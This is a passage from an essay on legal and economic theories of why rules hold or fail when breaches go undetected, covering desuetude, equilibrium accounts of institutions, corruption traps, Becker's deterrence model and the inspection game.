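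Hidden breaches could hardly satisfy this test. They are not open or notorious, and officials who would prosecute if they knew about them have no policy of non-enforcement. Neely based the doctrine on fair notice, because after decades of open tolerance people have no warning that they might be prosecuted. But someone who conceals a breach usually does expect trouble if it comes out. Neely observed that Printz, as a lawyer, would surely not have left such a blatant paper trail if he had thought he was doing anything wrong. Concealment is therefore some evidence that people still regard the rule as in force. The Roman argument doesn't cover hidden breaches either, since people who break a law in secret have not shown anyone that they reject it. Only Kelsen's late formula, which doesn't require breaches to be open, might allow hidden ones to end a rule.

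Cases are harder when officials know that breaches are common but not who commits them. Speeding is open and pervasive, but the authorities punish a great many drivers, so they have no policy of non-enforcement. Suppose instead that a government published yearly estimates of how often people broke some rule, but for decades employed nobody to look for offenders. A defendant in West Virginia could argue that this was a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement. The argument would rest on toleration, shown by the government's visible decision not to look, rather than on the difficulty of detection.

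Adams's test of efficacy gives almost the opposite results to desuetude. Adams counts a rule as effective if officials could enforce it but choose not to, although desuetude may end such a rule where courts accept the doctrine. A rule whose breaches nobody can find may be quite ineffective on this test, but desuetude doesn't apply to it.

### Rules that exist only on paper

The main objection to Hart's account is that a rule accepted only by officials may have no effect in practice. If the public ignores a statute and no breach reaches a court, officials may do little more to accept the statute than agree, when asked, that it is law.

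The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha describes a similar case on a larger scale. While Yap, in Micronesia, was under American trusteeship, it had a legislature, a few judges and a legal code transplanted from the United States. Few of the islanders knew what was in the code, and they settled many of their disputes by traditional means. Tamanaha concludes that a state legal system existed all the same, and that theorists should drop the requirement of general obedience. Adams replies that the system governed the administration and much of life in the capital, so it existed, but over fewer people than it claimed. If it had controlled only its own officials, it would have been more like a club with rules for its members. Hart's first condition, general obedience, rules out such a system even if its officials accept its rules.

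That reply doesn't help with a single ignored rule inside a working system, which Hart accepts as valid. His defenders can concede that such a rule may have no practical force, but point out that it still determines what a court must do if a case arrives. The Washington restaurant Acts had gone unenforced for generations. Once the Supreme Court declared them enforceable, a restaurant owner who turned Black customers away could be fined $100 under at least the 1873 Act, although Congress had passed nothing new. This was possible because officials had continued to accept old statutes as law.

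In Washington, though, the refusals were easy to prove once somebody decided to prosecute. If officials have no means of finding breaches, no case reaches them and their readiness to apply the rule goes untested. The rule may still be valid, but it can affect what people do only through their beliefs about the rule and about one another.

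## Rules as patterns of mutual expectation

Some theorists hold that an institution consists of people's expectations about one another's behaviour, together with the conduct those expectations support. In the United States, drivers keep to the right because they expect others to do so and want to avoid a crash. The traffic code also requires it, but the economists Greif and Kingston (2011) argue in *Institutions* that people respond to the expected behaviour of others and not to the rule itself. A law requiring women to drive on the right and men on the left would fail, because anyone who expected others to obey it would have no safe side to drive on.

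The American philosopher David Lewis gave the first game-theoretic account of this kind in *Convention* (1969). According to Hindriks's *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (2021), Lewis counted a regularity as a convention if people conform to it, expect others to conform, prefer to conform as long as others do, and have common knowledge of all this. Such a convention hardly needs policing. For example, if everyone else drives on the right, a driver on the left endangers herself whether or not anyone reports her.

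Taxes and export controls, by contrast, pose cooperation problems. As in Ostrom's game, each person gains by breaking the rule while the others keep to it. Later theorists added sanctions to outweigh that gain, which makes police and judges part of the pattern of mutual expectation. Their likely actions matter to a driver in the same way as those of other drivers.

In Massachusetts, the speed limit on highways is 65 mph. Greif and Kingston report that police sometimes stop cars travelling at 85 mph but never at 68. Saying that drivers and police follow an informal limit of 75 names this behaviour without explaining it. Hindriks and Guala (2014) sketch an explanation in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*. It would be pointless for police to fine everyone slightly above 65, so they concentrate on cars at about 75 and above. Drivers then have a reason to stay below 75 but little reason to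 slow down further, so each side behaves as the other expects.

### Basu on ink and paper

The economist Basu (2018), in *The Republic of Beliefs*, applies the idea to legislation. Suppose a coal mine would bring in revenue R at a cost of C, and a new law prohibits mining. If the owner has a probability p of paying a fine F, the mine is now worthwhile only when

R − C − pF > 0

Economists usually treat pF as something the law has added. Basu objects that a law is only ink on paper. If the police, the judges and everyone else behaved exactly as before, the owner would make just as much money. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish*, he complains that economists had attributed "robotic qualities" to officials, who have aims of their own. Once officials are included as players, he argues, a law can only make people expect one of the equilibria that were already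 possible, which they then bring about by acting on that expectation.

Basu illustrates this with two citizens and an enforcer. The citizens can cooperate or defect, and the enforcer can look away or fine defectors. In each cell below, the last number is the enforcer's payoff. Where only one citizen defects, the cooperator's payoff comes first.

| | Enforcer looks away | Enforcer fines defectors |
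|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| One defects | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the two citizens expect the enforcer to ignore defection, both defect, and ignoring it is then the enforcer's best choice. If they expect fines, both cooperate, and the enforcer does better by staying ready to fine. Both patterns are equilibria, whether or not there is a law.

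The cooperative outcome is fragile, however. Once someone has defected, the enforcer gets 2 for looking away and 1 for imposing the fine. An enforcer who could wait to see what the citizens did would therefore let defectors off, and citizens who foresaw this would defect. Greif and Kingston set a stricter standard, which Basu's table does not meet. They require a threat of punishment to be credible when someone would have to carry it out, even if that situation never arises.

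Odorović (2020) makes a related objection in a review of Basu's book. Enforcing the speed limit is a burden for a police officer, and the game doesn't show why she would do it. If her superiors would punish her for looking away, that punishment belongs in the payoff table. And since nobody would punish her for ignoring speeders if there were no speed limit, the law seems to change payoffs. Basu can reply that the rules about police officers are ink on paper too, and that the officer is responding to what she expects her superiors to do. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the superiors would act.

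### Who makes the enforcers enforce?

The same difficulty arises at every level of enforcement. A driver ignores the speed limit because he expects the police officer to look away. The officer looks away because she expects the local court not to mind, and the local court expects the same of the supreme court. Greif and Kingston complain that theorists often end this regress with an assumption. The economist Yoram Barzel, for example, supposed that people who create a state first set up a way to overthrow it if it turns on them, and he assumed that it would work. Greif and Kingston say that Ostrom, too, leaves the incentives of monitors unexamined. This is somewhat unfair, since she listed reasons monitors might have for doing their job, though she didn't explain what keeps those reasons in place.

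One solution is to replace the chain with a circle, in which the people who punish are also the people who risk punishment. Greif's example is the Maghribi traders, a medieval network of merchants who employed one another as agents in distant ports. A merchant who cheated could expect the others to hear of it by letter and stop dealing with him. Since he then had no reputation left to lose, the others could expect him to cheat anyone who did hire him, so each had a selfish reason to join the boycott and nobody had to enforce it. Basu describes a harsher circle in India, where people who don't believe in caste may still shun those who break its rules, for fear that others will shun them if they don't.

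These circles work only if breaches become known, since people can't punish a breach they haven't discovered, however keen they are to punish. Greif and Kingston note that those who are to punish must know whom to punish and when, and must be willing and able to do it, and that the offender must have no easy way to escape. Discovery is not enough if a later step fails. For example, an exporter who expects senior officials to block any case about smuggled AI chips has little to fear from the inspector who finds them.

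### A corruption trap in numbers

The same law can have one equilibrium in which most people comply and another in which hardly anyone does. *Anger and Enforcement* (Akerlof 2016) models this with two people. One decides whether to comply with a rule. The other sees any breach, but gets angry enough to punish it only if a reasonable person, meaning someone with a sense of duty, would have complied in the same circumstances.

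Suppose that officials in a licensing office can take bribes worth 6 to them. Conscientious officials would feel guilt worth 2, and the rest would feel none. A colleague who notices a bribe can report it, which leads to a penalty of 10. Suppose also that colleagues notice 70% of bribes, whereas Akerlof's observer always sees the breach.

An honest office and a corrupt one can have the same law, penalty and detection probability but different expectations. In the honest office, everyone expects a conscientious official to refuse bribes. Colleagues are therefore indignant about bribes and report the ones they notice, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 10 = 7. This exceeds the 6 that a bribe is worth, so even officials without a conscience refuse. In the corrupt office, everyone expects even conscientious officials to take bribes. Colleagues are indifferent to the bribes they notice and don't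 report them, so the expected penalty is zero. Guilt worth 2 does not outweigh a gain of 6, so everyone takes bribes, which confirms the expectation.

The honest office depends on detection. If colleagues notice fewer than 60% of bribes, the expected penalty falls below 6 and officials without a conscience start taking them. Below 40%, penalty and guilt together no longer outweigh the bribe, so conscientious officials take bribes too. Colleagues then have no grounds for indignation, and only the corrupt equilibrium is left. In the corrupt office, better detection alone changes nothing, because colleagues could notice every bribe and still report none.

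Akerlof's model is static, but he suggests that past tolerance would tend to keep a society in the corrupt equilibrium even after its capacity to punish improved. An office that slipped below 40% might therefore stay corrupt after detection had returned to 70%. A society can escape only if people stop seeing corruption as reasonable, which he thinks takes a "big push" on many fronts at once. He cites Persson, Rothstein and Teorell, who found that large, lasting declines in corruption, such as those in nineteenth-century Sweden and more recently in Hong Kong, generally coincided with such efforts.

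Akerlof describes the direct evidence for this mechanism as a scattering. He cites surveys in which people justify their own corruption by saying that everyone does it, and the high tolerance of teacher absence in countries where it is common. In Indian government schools, about a quarter of teachers were absent, but dismissals for absence were extremely rare. An empty classroom is easy to notice, so poor detection can't be the main reason for the lack of dismissals.

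In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) looked for two equilibria in an experiment with 288 students in Kosovo, where many people regard the judiciary as corrupt. A student playing an official had to provide a service to a citizen but could demand a bribe of up to 200 units. In one version, the law punished only the official, and a citizen who paid and then reported the bribe raised the official's chance of punishment to 40%. In another version, the official could also pass at least 20 units to a judge, who could cut that chance to 20%. The judge kept the money either way, so had no financial reason to help the official.

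An official who demanded nothing earned 500. If he demanded 200, passed on 20, and the citizen paid and reported, he could expect 510 from a lenient judge but only 390 from a strict one. His best choice therefore depended on how he expected an indifferent judge to rule. Adding the judge significantly increased the number of officials who demanded bribes and reduced the number of citizens who reported them. Bribe demands were then about as common as under a law that punished both sides.

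Dasgupta and Radoniqi attribute this to the students' distrust of judges. That is plausible, but they didn't measure beliefs, and adding a judge also gave officials a new way to reduce their risk. The experiment had no comparison group from a country with trusted courts, where students might have reacted similarly.

### When the incentive almost disappears

The American philosopher John Searle explained institutions by collective acceptance instead. On his view, a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept that it counts as money in a certain context. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality*, object that this doesn't tell us what people take the paper to be when they take it to be money. Searle's answer refers to buying, selling and owning, which are also institutional terms. Critics have replied that some of these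 terms can be understood independently of the others. In *The Incentivized Action View of Institutional Facts and the Searlean View*, Smit and his co-authors answer that the critics merely assert this, because if all the terms are irreducibly institutional, the explanation is circular whichever term it starts from.

Smit and colleagues propose to define institutional facts by what people have reason to do. Money is whatever people have reason to acquire for exchange. A border is a line between two areas towards which people have different incentives, and someone owns a thing if others have reason not to interfere with their use of it. The reasons can come from anywhere, including threats, reputation and moral belief. Seventeenth-century traders on the Amsterdam exchange dealt in options and forward contracts that were legally doubtful or illegal, and relied largely on reputation to secure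 what they had bought. But there must be some reason, and they write that a border nobody has any reason to heed will eventually disappear from the map.

Suppose crossing a border without a permit carries a fine of €1,000 and patrols catch one person in a thousand. The expected fine is €1. People still have a substantial reason not to cross if they think it wrong, but otherwise only that €1 deters them. Even then, the border formally survives, because the definition sets no minimum for how strong the reason must be. It may also survive in a fuller sense, because it affects what tax collectors, insurers and land buyers have reason to do.

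A single prohibition has less to support it. If nobody can detect a breach and nobody thinks it wrong, the only reason left is a judge's reason to impose the penalty if a case ever reached her. Searle can more easily say that the prohibition still exists, because people still accept the text as law. But this shows only that the prohibition is valid, which Hart could already explain by the practice of officials.

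### Hindriks on weak institutions

The philosopher Hindriks (2021) argues in *Institutions and their strength* that a pure equilibrium theory can't describe a weak institution. If an institution is a stable regularity of behaviour, then in a city that prohibits littering but where almost everyone litters, the institution is littering. Hindriks grants that equilibrium theorists can explain why people litter. The expected penalty may be too low, perhaps because detecting breaches takes a lot of effort, as it often does when people hide them. But these theorists can't express the gap between what people do and what they are supposed to do.

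Hindriks therefore defines the norm separately from the behaviour. A social norm exists in a population if a substantial number of its members expect others to believe that people ought to act in a certain way. They needn't believe it themselves, so the definition is less demanding than Hart's, which required acceptance. By Hindriks's definition, the village that fasts only in public still has a norm of fasting, as long as the villagers think their neighbours believe people ought to fast.

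A norm governs a practice if a substantial number of participants give it non-trivial weight, meaning that it makes them more inclined to comply, even if not enough to do so. Hindriks's example is the rule that guests should bring wine to a dinner party, in a circle where people feel its pull but many come without a bottle. An institution is a norm that governs a practice. Applied to a speed limit, his five conditions are roughly these:

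1. Many drivers expect others to believe that one ought to keep to the limit.
2. They expect some drivers to keep to it and others to exceed it.
3. They believe that they ought to keep to it, or expect that someone may penalise speeding, or both.
4. For these reasons they are more inclined to keep to the limit than they would otherwise be.
5. Either keeping to the limit or exceeding it is an equilibrium.

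If only the first condition holds, there is a norm but no institution.

Hindriks measures a rule's strength differently for coordination and cooperation. For a convention such as driving on one side of the road, he divides the share of people expected to conform by the share at which people would switch to the alternative. The strength of such a convention has little to do with catching offenders. The expectations behind it can also change fast. In 1967, after an information campaign, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in less than a day, although the change was widely unpopular.

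It matters much more for cooperation. As in Ostrom's game, c is the payoff for complying when others comply. Hindriks writes d for the higher payoff from breaking the rule alone, δₙ for the weight people give the norm itself, and δₛ for the expected cost of the sanction. Leaving aside a tiny margin that breaks ties, the strength of the institution is

(δₙ + δₛ) / (d − c)

People have more motivation than they need to comply when the strength is above 1, and too little when it is below 1. Hindriks's example is an honour code against cheating in exams, with d = 20 and c = 10. At one university, students give the expected sanctions a weight of 4 and the code a weight of 2, so the code's strength is 6/10 = 0.6 and cheating is widespread. At another, students give the sanctions the same weight but the code a weight of 8, so its strength is 12/10 = 1.2 and they comply.

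Detection enters through δₛ, which depends on the probability of a sanction as well as its severity. Suppose the weight of 4 comes from a 20% chance of a penalty worth 20. Changing only that chance gives the following strengths:

| Chance that a cheat is punished | First university | Second university |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The first university needs to punish just over four in ten cheats, and the second just over one in ten. Even the second university's more scrupulous students would cheat if nobody checked, but because of their scruples it needs to check much less.

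This measure treats all students at a university as alike, so at a strength of 0.6 every one of them cheats, just as they would without the code, even though the code governs their conduct in Hindriks's sense. A rule can therefore govern without having any practical force. Real students differ in how much they are tempted, and a code too weak to stop most of them may still stop those who have little to gain. That would fit the Welsh drivers, whose average speed fell when the limit was lowered but stayed above the new limit.

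### Is a widely broken rule still an institution?

In *Understanding Institutions* (2016), the philosopher Francesco Guala describes institutions as effective rules, "rules that people are motivated to follow". Hindriks, with whom he had earlier worked out a theory, objects that this account requires people to comply and so excludes weak institutions. Hindriks holds that a rule can govern a practice even if most people break it.

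Guala's best reply is that when an official rule fails, a similar rule is usually in effect. On the Massachusetts highways, that rule is a limit of about 75 mph, which describes how drivers behave and explains which cars the police stop. The posted limit of 65 is a signal that helps keep this pattern in place. Calling the posted limit an institution in its own right would explain nothing more, and would make a failed rule sound more successful than it is.

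This works less well for the honour code at the first university. Students there cheat because it pays, whatever the others do, and not because they follow a more lenient rule. Hindriks and Guala agreed in their joint paper that mutual defection of this sort is not an institution, so Guala would have to say that the university has only a failed attempt at an institution governing honesty in exams. Yet the students know what the code requires, feel some guilt about breaking it and worry about getting caught. Hindriks can describe all of this. He can also distinguish the code from a law that has lost all influence, whereas Guala's definition puts the two in the same class. One such law is France's 1799 ban on women wearing trousers, which ministers proposed to repeal in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it.

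Hindriks's position is more convincing where breaches often go undetected, because a rule that falls slightly short of securing compliance is very different from one that nobody remembers. But his distinction is hard to apply. In his model, an honour code with a strength of 0.9 and one with a strength of 0.1 produce the same amount of cheating, so they look the same in compliance figures. A modest increase in detection would reveal the difference, because it would stop the cheating under the stronger code but not under the weaker one.

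## Rules as prices: the deterrence calculation and the inspection game

Economists who study enforcement usually leave out the weight people give to a norm and treat the sanction as a price that a violator pays with some probability. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave this idea its modern form. In his model, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits, and a person breaks a rule if they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money.

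In the simplest version, people care only about average gains and losses. If a breach brings a gain g, and the violator pays a penalty F with probability p, the breach pays when

g > p × F

If breaking a rule brings a gain of 100 and the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty equals the gain when the probability of sanction is 10%. Breaking the rule is worthwhile at a probability of 5%, where the expected penalty is 50, but not at 15%, where it is 150.

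A 1% chance of a 10,000 fine and a 50% chance of a 200 fine both cost an offender 100 on average, but the first is much cheaper for the state to enforce. Catching and convicting people takes police, judges and equipment, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state loses least by pushing the probability of punishment towards zero and raising the penalty to match. If offenders dislike risk, the case is stronger still, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than its average cost suggests. Rules can therefore deter strongly even when detection is rare, and the rarity may be deliberate. Because enforcement is costly, Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished" rather than aiming for perfect compliance.

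Becker did not think this extreme policy suited ordinary crime. Studies of seven major felonies in the United States suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his model this means that offenders like risk, so convicting fewer of them but punishing them more severely would encourage crime. Another possible explanation is that offenders have only a vague idea of the penalty and so respond weakly to changes in it.

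### Where heavy penalties stop working

A fine can't deter beyond what the violator can pay. If a firm with assets of 400 faces a fine of 1,000, it can lose only 400, so the chance of being fined needed to deter a gain of 100 rises from 10% to 25%. Raising the fine further makes no difference. CDDRL's *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs*, a Stanford University research brief on a model by Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, notes that corporations can limit the consequences of misconduct by declaring bankruptcy. Authorities also hesitate to impose very large fines because they would hurt employees and customers. Fining managers personally avoids that problem, but shareholders can reimburse them or buy insurance against the fines.

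Severe penalties can also make convictions harder to obtain. Becker mentioned that judges or juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, and the economist James Andreoni later built a model in which they do. Suppose the police detect 10% of breaches and juries convict in 80% of those cases when the penalty is 1,000, so the expected penalty is 80. If doubling the penalty cuts the conviction rate to 30%, the expected penalty falls to 60.

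Very high penalties for small offences also weaken what economists call marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser crime rather than a worse one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives an assailant no further reason to stop short of murder. Consistent with this, Crino, Immordino and Piccolo, in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, found in fifty years of data on US inmates that crimes were less severe where punishment rose more steeply with the severity of the crime. States with steeper scales may differ in other ways, so the association may not be causal.

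Stigler added that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, since people who comply still risk a penalty. If violators face a 10% chance of a penalty and everyone else faces 4%, compliance reduces the risk by only six percentage points. A penalty of 1,000 then deters violations that would gain the violator up to 60, compared with up to 100 if innocent people were never punished.

### Inspectors who respond to violators

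In Becker's model, the government sets the probability of detection much as it sets the fine. But inspectors, like Basu's officials, may respond to what they expect others to do, and look less hard when they expect to find little. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, contrasted a driver deciding whether to speed with someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. The police have a reason to patrol more when more people speed, but the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as if it were the weather.

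The inspection game models this with two players, a firm and an inspector, who choose without seeing each other's choice. A firm that violates the rule gains g if undetected. If caught, it forfeits that gain and loses F. An inspection costs the inspector c, and catching a breach is worth b, which is more than c. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
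|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | −F, b − c | g, 0 |
| Firm complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspected, the firm would comply, and inspecting would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the firm would violate, and inspecting would be worthwhile again. So there is no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

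Let q be the inspection rate. A firm that violates can expect g(1 − q) − Fq, and a firm that complies gets 0. These are equal when

q = g / (g + F)

Let v be the violation rate. An inspection brings the inspector vb − c on average, and staying at home brings 0. These are equal when

v = c / b

The penalty appears in the formula for inspections but not in the one for violations. With a gain of 100, an inspection cost of 20 and a catch worth 100, different penalties lead to these results:

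| Penalty | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Breaches caught per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.7% | 20% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 20% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 20% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 20% | 2 |

(At a penalty of 1,000 the inspection rate is 9.1% and not the 10% of Becker's formula, because here a firm that gets caught also forfeits its gain.)

This is Tsebelis's result that a higher penalty reduces inspections but leaves the level of violations unchanged. He accepted that violations may fall at first. Inspectors then notice that they are finding fewer violations and inspect less, so violations rise again. Anyone who saw only the last column of the table might conclude that the heavier penalty had worked.

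By the same reasoning, making honest work more rewarding doesn't reduce violations either. Changing the inspector's payoffs does. If better equipment halves the cost of an inspection, the violation rate falls from 20% to 10%. Tsebelis applied the argument to drivers, regulated firms and states under economic sanctions. As indirect evidence, he cited a 1978 review by Nagin, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. But poor data would produce the same inconclusive findings even if penalties worked.

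### Can the inspector keep a promise?

Tsebelis's result holds only if the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that it fails when the policy-maker, here the inspector, moves first. Suppose that the inspector in the example announces a rate of 10% and keeps to it. At a penalty of 1,000, this is less than one percentage point above the 9.1% that leaves firms indifferent, but it is enough to make every firm comply, so violations fall from 20% to zero.

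A higher penalty lowers the inspection rate needed for compliance. If the budget allows inspections only 5% of the time, every firm violates at a penalty of 1,000, because that rate is below the 9.1% threshold. At a penalty of 2,000, every firm complies at the same inspection rate. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it, and they regard the idea as a natural fit for inspection.

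The promise is hard to keep once everyone complies. The inspector then pays for inspections that find nothing, and one who cares only about catching violators would do better to stop. Tsebelis considered an inspector who chooses a rate first, and argued that any rate above the equilibrium would fall back for this reason. That is true only if the inspector can abandon the announced rate. A legislature that cares about the violations themselves could fix the rate by law and fund it from a separate budget. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, similarly objected that Tsebelis treats the police as unsupervised when they are supervised. As with Basu's police officer, this does not explain why the supervisors would insist on the rate.

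The result also depends on the choice being all-or-nothing and the change in the penalty being fairly small. Suppose a violator keeps the gain of 100 even when caught. If the fine is 90, everyone violates, even when the fine is certain. Raising the fine to 110 brings the violation rate down to 20%, and further increases have no effect. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, studied firms that can choose among several levels of spending on, for example, pollution control. In his model, the schedule of fines determines which levels firms alternate between, but the inspector's costs and benefits determine how often they choose each. A large change in the schedule could therefore make firms switch from gross violations to minor ones. If catching a minor violation is worth less to the inspector, firms would also violate more often.

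Franckx makes explicit the further assumption that inspectors don't care how large the penalty is. If cases with heavier fines help an inspector's career more, b rises with the penalty and the violation rate c/b falls. Tsebelis (1993) defended the result in *Penalty and Crime* by deriving it from two further models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more than two strategies.

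People may also never settle into the mixed equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) simulates limited numbers of inspectors and citizens who imitate one another, and reports that the paradox disappears. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which employers decided whether to inspect and employees decided whether to work or shirk. In the equilibrium of a single round, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. Employers in the experiment inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. The pairs played repeatedly, which allows other equilibria with less shirking. Shirking fell to 29% when employers could also pay to punish employees after an inspection, and to the same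 level when they could pay to reward them instead. It fell to 15% when employers could give rewards without inspecting first. A selfish employer in a single round would never pay to punish or reward anyone, so the simple game leaves out something that mattered to these players.

### Inspectors judged by their catches

In the inspection game, b is whatever makes a catch worthwhile, and many agencies report catches as achievements. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which could report that in one year it had inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. He complained that no one can tell from such figures how much enforcement is right.

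Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, analyse an authority that sees only how many offenders an inspector catches. A low number may mean that strict monitoring has left few offenders and the inspector catches most of them, or that monitoring is lax and the inspector catches a few of many. For illustration, suppose that employees' gains from breaking a rule are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and that the penalty is 1,000. If the inspector catches 20% of offenders, the 80% of employees with gains above 200 offend, and the inspector catches 16% of the workforce. If the inspector catches 80% of offenders, only 20% of employees offend, and the inspector again catches 16%.

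The authority can't tell these situations apart, so it must pay the inspector the same in both, and the inspector will choose the one that takes less work. In this example, no payment scheme based on catches can raise the detection probability above 50%, and at least half the employees keep offending. Doubling the penalty halves that maximum to 25%, because people are easier to deter and offenders become scarce sooner. Half the employees still offend. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that with other patterns of gains, harsher expected punishment can even reduce deterrence.

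Their results change if the inspector strongly wants to prevent offences. Such an inspector already monitors intensively, and a bonus for each catch gives them a reason to monitor less, so that more people offend and can be caught. In *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, Andreozzi (2004) likewise reached the opposite conclusion from Tsebelis, who advised raising the inspector's payoff. Rewards for inspectors are therefore risky unless somebody can measure violations independently of the inspectors' records, for instance by random audits.

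### How small chances accumulate

The probability in these models refers to one breach or one period. Stigler gave the formula for somebody who keeps going. If each attempt carries an independent chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over twenty years it is about 64%.

Breaking the rule can still be profitable. Suppose a firm gains 100 from a breach every year and pays 1,000 in any year in which inspectors catch it. Over ten years it gains 1,000 and pays 500 on average, so it comes out ahead despite the 40% chance of getting caught at least once. But if discovering one breach also exposes all the earlier ones, and the firm has to pay for each, the first year's breach has ten chances to come to light and the last year's has one. The expected penalties then add up to about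 2,400, well over twice the gain. Record-keeping duties and long limitation periods can therefore strengthen deterrence even if the yearly detection rate stays the same.

The formula also assumes that everyone faces the same risk. Suppose instead that a tenth of firms face a 50% chance of being caught each year and the rest face none. The average is still 5%, but after ten years inspectors will have caught only about 10% of the firms.

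Stigler thought the risk of being caught rises after each arrest, because the authorities learn an offender's habits. He concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to steal rarely but try for very large sums.

### What would-be violators believe

Deterrence depends on the perceived probability of detection. In the example with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 1,000, someone who faces a 5% risk but believes it is 12% will comply. Norwegian drivers, who overestimate their chance of getting caught for speeding, may slow down for this reason. An agency that secretly doubles its inspections will catch more people but deter nobody new until people learn of the change.

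Penalties are usually public but inspection rates often aren't, so people might try to infer the inspection rate from the penalty. A heavy fine could suggest that the authorities take the offence seriously and look hard for it. It could also suggest, in line with Becker's argument, that the authorities are relying on the fine because they seldom look.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this in an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The potential taker knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the detection probability. In some groups the third member chose the sanction, in others the member who chose the detection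 probability also chose the sanction, and in the rest a computer drew it at random. Potential takers stated the detection probability they expected at each possible sanction, and could earn money for a correct answer.

When a person had chosen the sanction, higher sanctions went together with higher detection probabilities. On average, potential takers didn't anticipate this. Their average estimate of the detection probability at the highest sanction ranged from three percentage points above their estimate at the lowest to five points below it, depending on who or what had set the sanction. Individual takers disagreed, with 34% expecting detection to rise with the sanction and 33% expecting it to fall. Higher sanctions reduced taking directly, not by making people think that detection was more likely.

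The enforcers' behaviour contradicts Tsebelis's prediction that enforcement relaxes as penalties rise. But the enforcers earned nothing from catching anyone, so those who paid for more detection presumably cared about the charity or about punishing takers. This departs from the assumption that inspectors are indifferent to the size of the penalty. There is also little evidence on high sanctions, because only four of the 151 groups in which a person chose the sanction had the highest one. Even the lowest available detection probability, 25%, is far above the chance of a fine for most speeding.

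### When discounts for self-reporting backfire

Authorities that detect few breaches often offer a lower fine to firms that report themselves or set up a compliance programme. According to CDDRL, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer find that such discounts can increase total harm, because a firm can profit from misconduct while it goes undetected and then report itself for a lower fine. They consider such policies likely to be worse than ones that give firms less room to act strategically, though they don't claim that the discounts always increase harm.

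Reducing fines for firms that report themselves can give a compliant firm a reason to break the rule. Suppose a firm would keep the 100 it gains from a breach but face a 12% chance of a 1,000 penalty. The expected penalty is 120, so the firm complies. If the authority then cuts the fine to 80 for any firm that reports itself, the firm can break the rule, report the breach and make a certain profit of 20.

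A smaller discount avoids this. If self-reporters pay 110, breaking the rule still costs more than it brings in, and a firm that has already broken it prefers paying 110 to staying silent and paying 120 on average. To set such a fine, the authority has to know fairly well both the gain and the chance that a violator is sanctioned. If it believes that it catches 12% of violators but really catches 5%, a guilty firm that knows the true rate expects to pay only 50 by staying silent, and won't report itself for 110.

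## The view that legitimacy and shared norms do most of the work

Economic models of deterrence treat everyone more or less as Holmes's bad man, who obeys only when disobedience would leave him worse off. Many psychologists, lawyers and political scientists disagree. They think most people follow most rules because they believe they should or because they expect others to, and would continue to do so without inspectors. Some economists are sympathetic to this view. Rasmusen had defended the power of penalties against Tsebelis, but in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2015) he writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and questions whether they are even the typical motive.

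Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, point out that coercion fails when a government can't monitor and punish people effectively, especially if the conduct is widespread or happens at home. Drivers put down their phones when they see a patrol car, but there are few patrol cars. If fear were the main reason for obeying, people would ignore any rule that officials could rarely check. Tyler and Mentovich add that surveillance can weaken people's own reasons for complying, because they come to see compliance as a way of avoiding fines. The authorities then have to watch them more closely. Both authors accept that deterrence can work well under the right conditions.

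### Tyler on fair procedure

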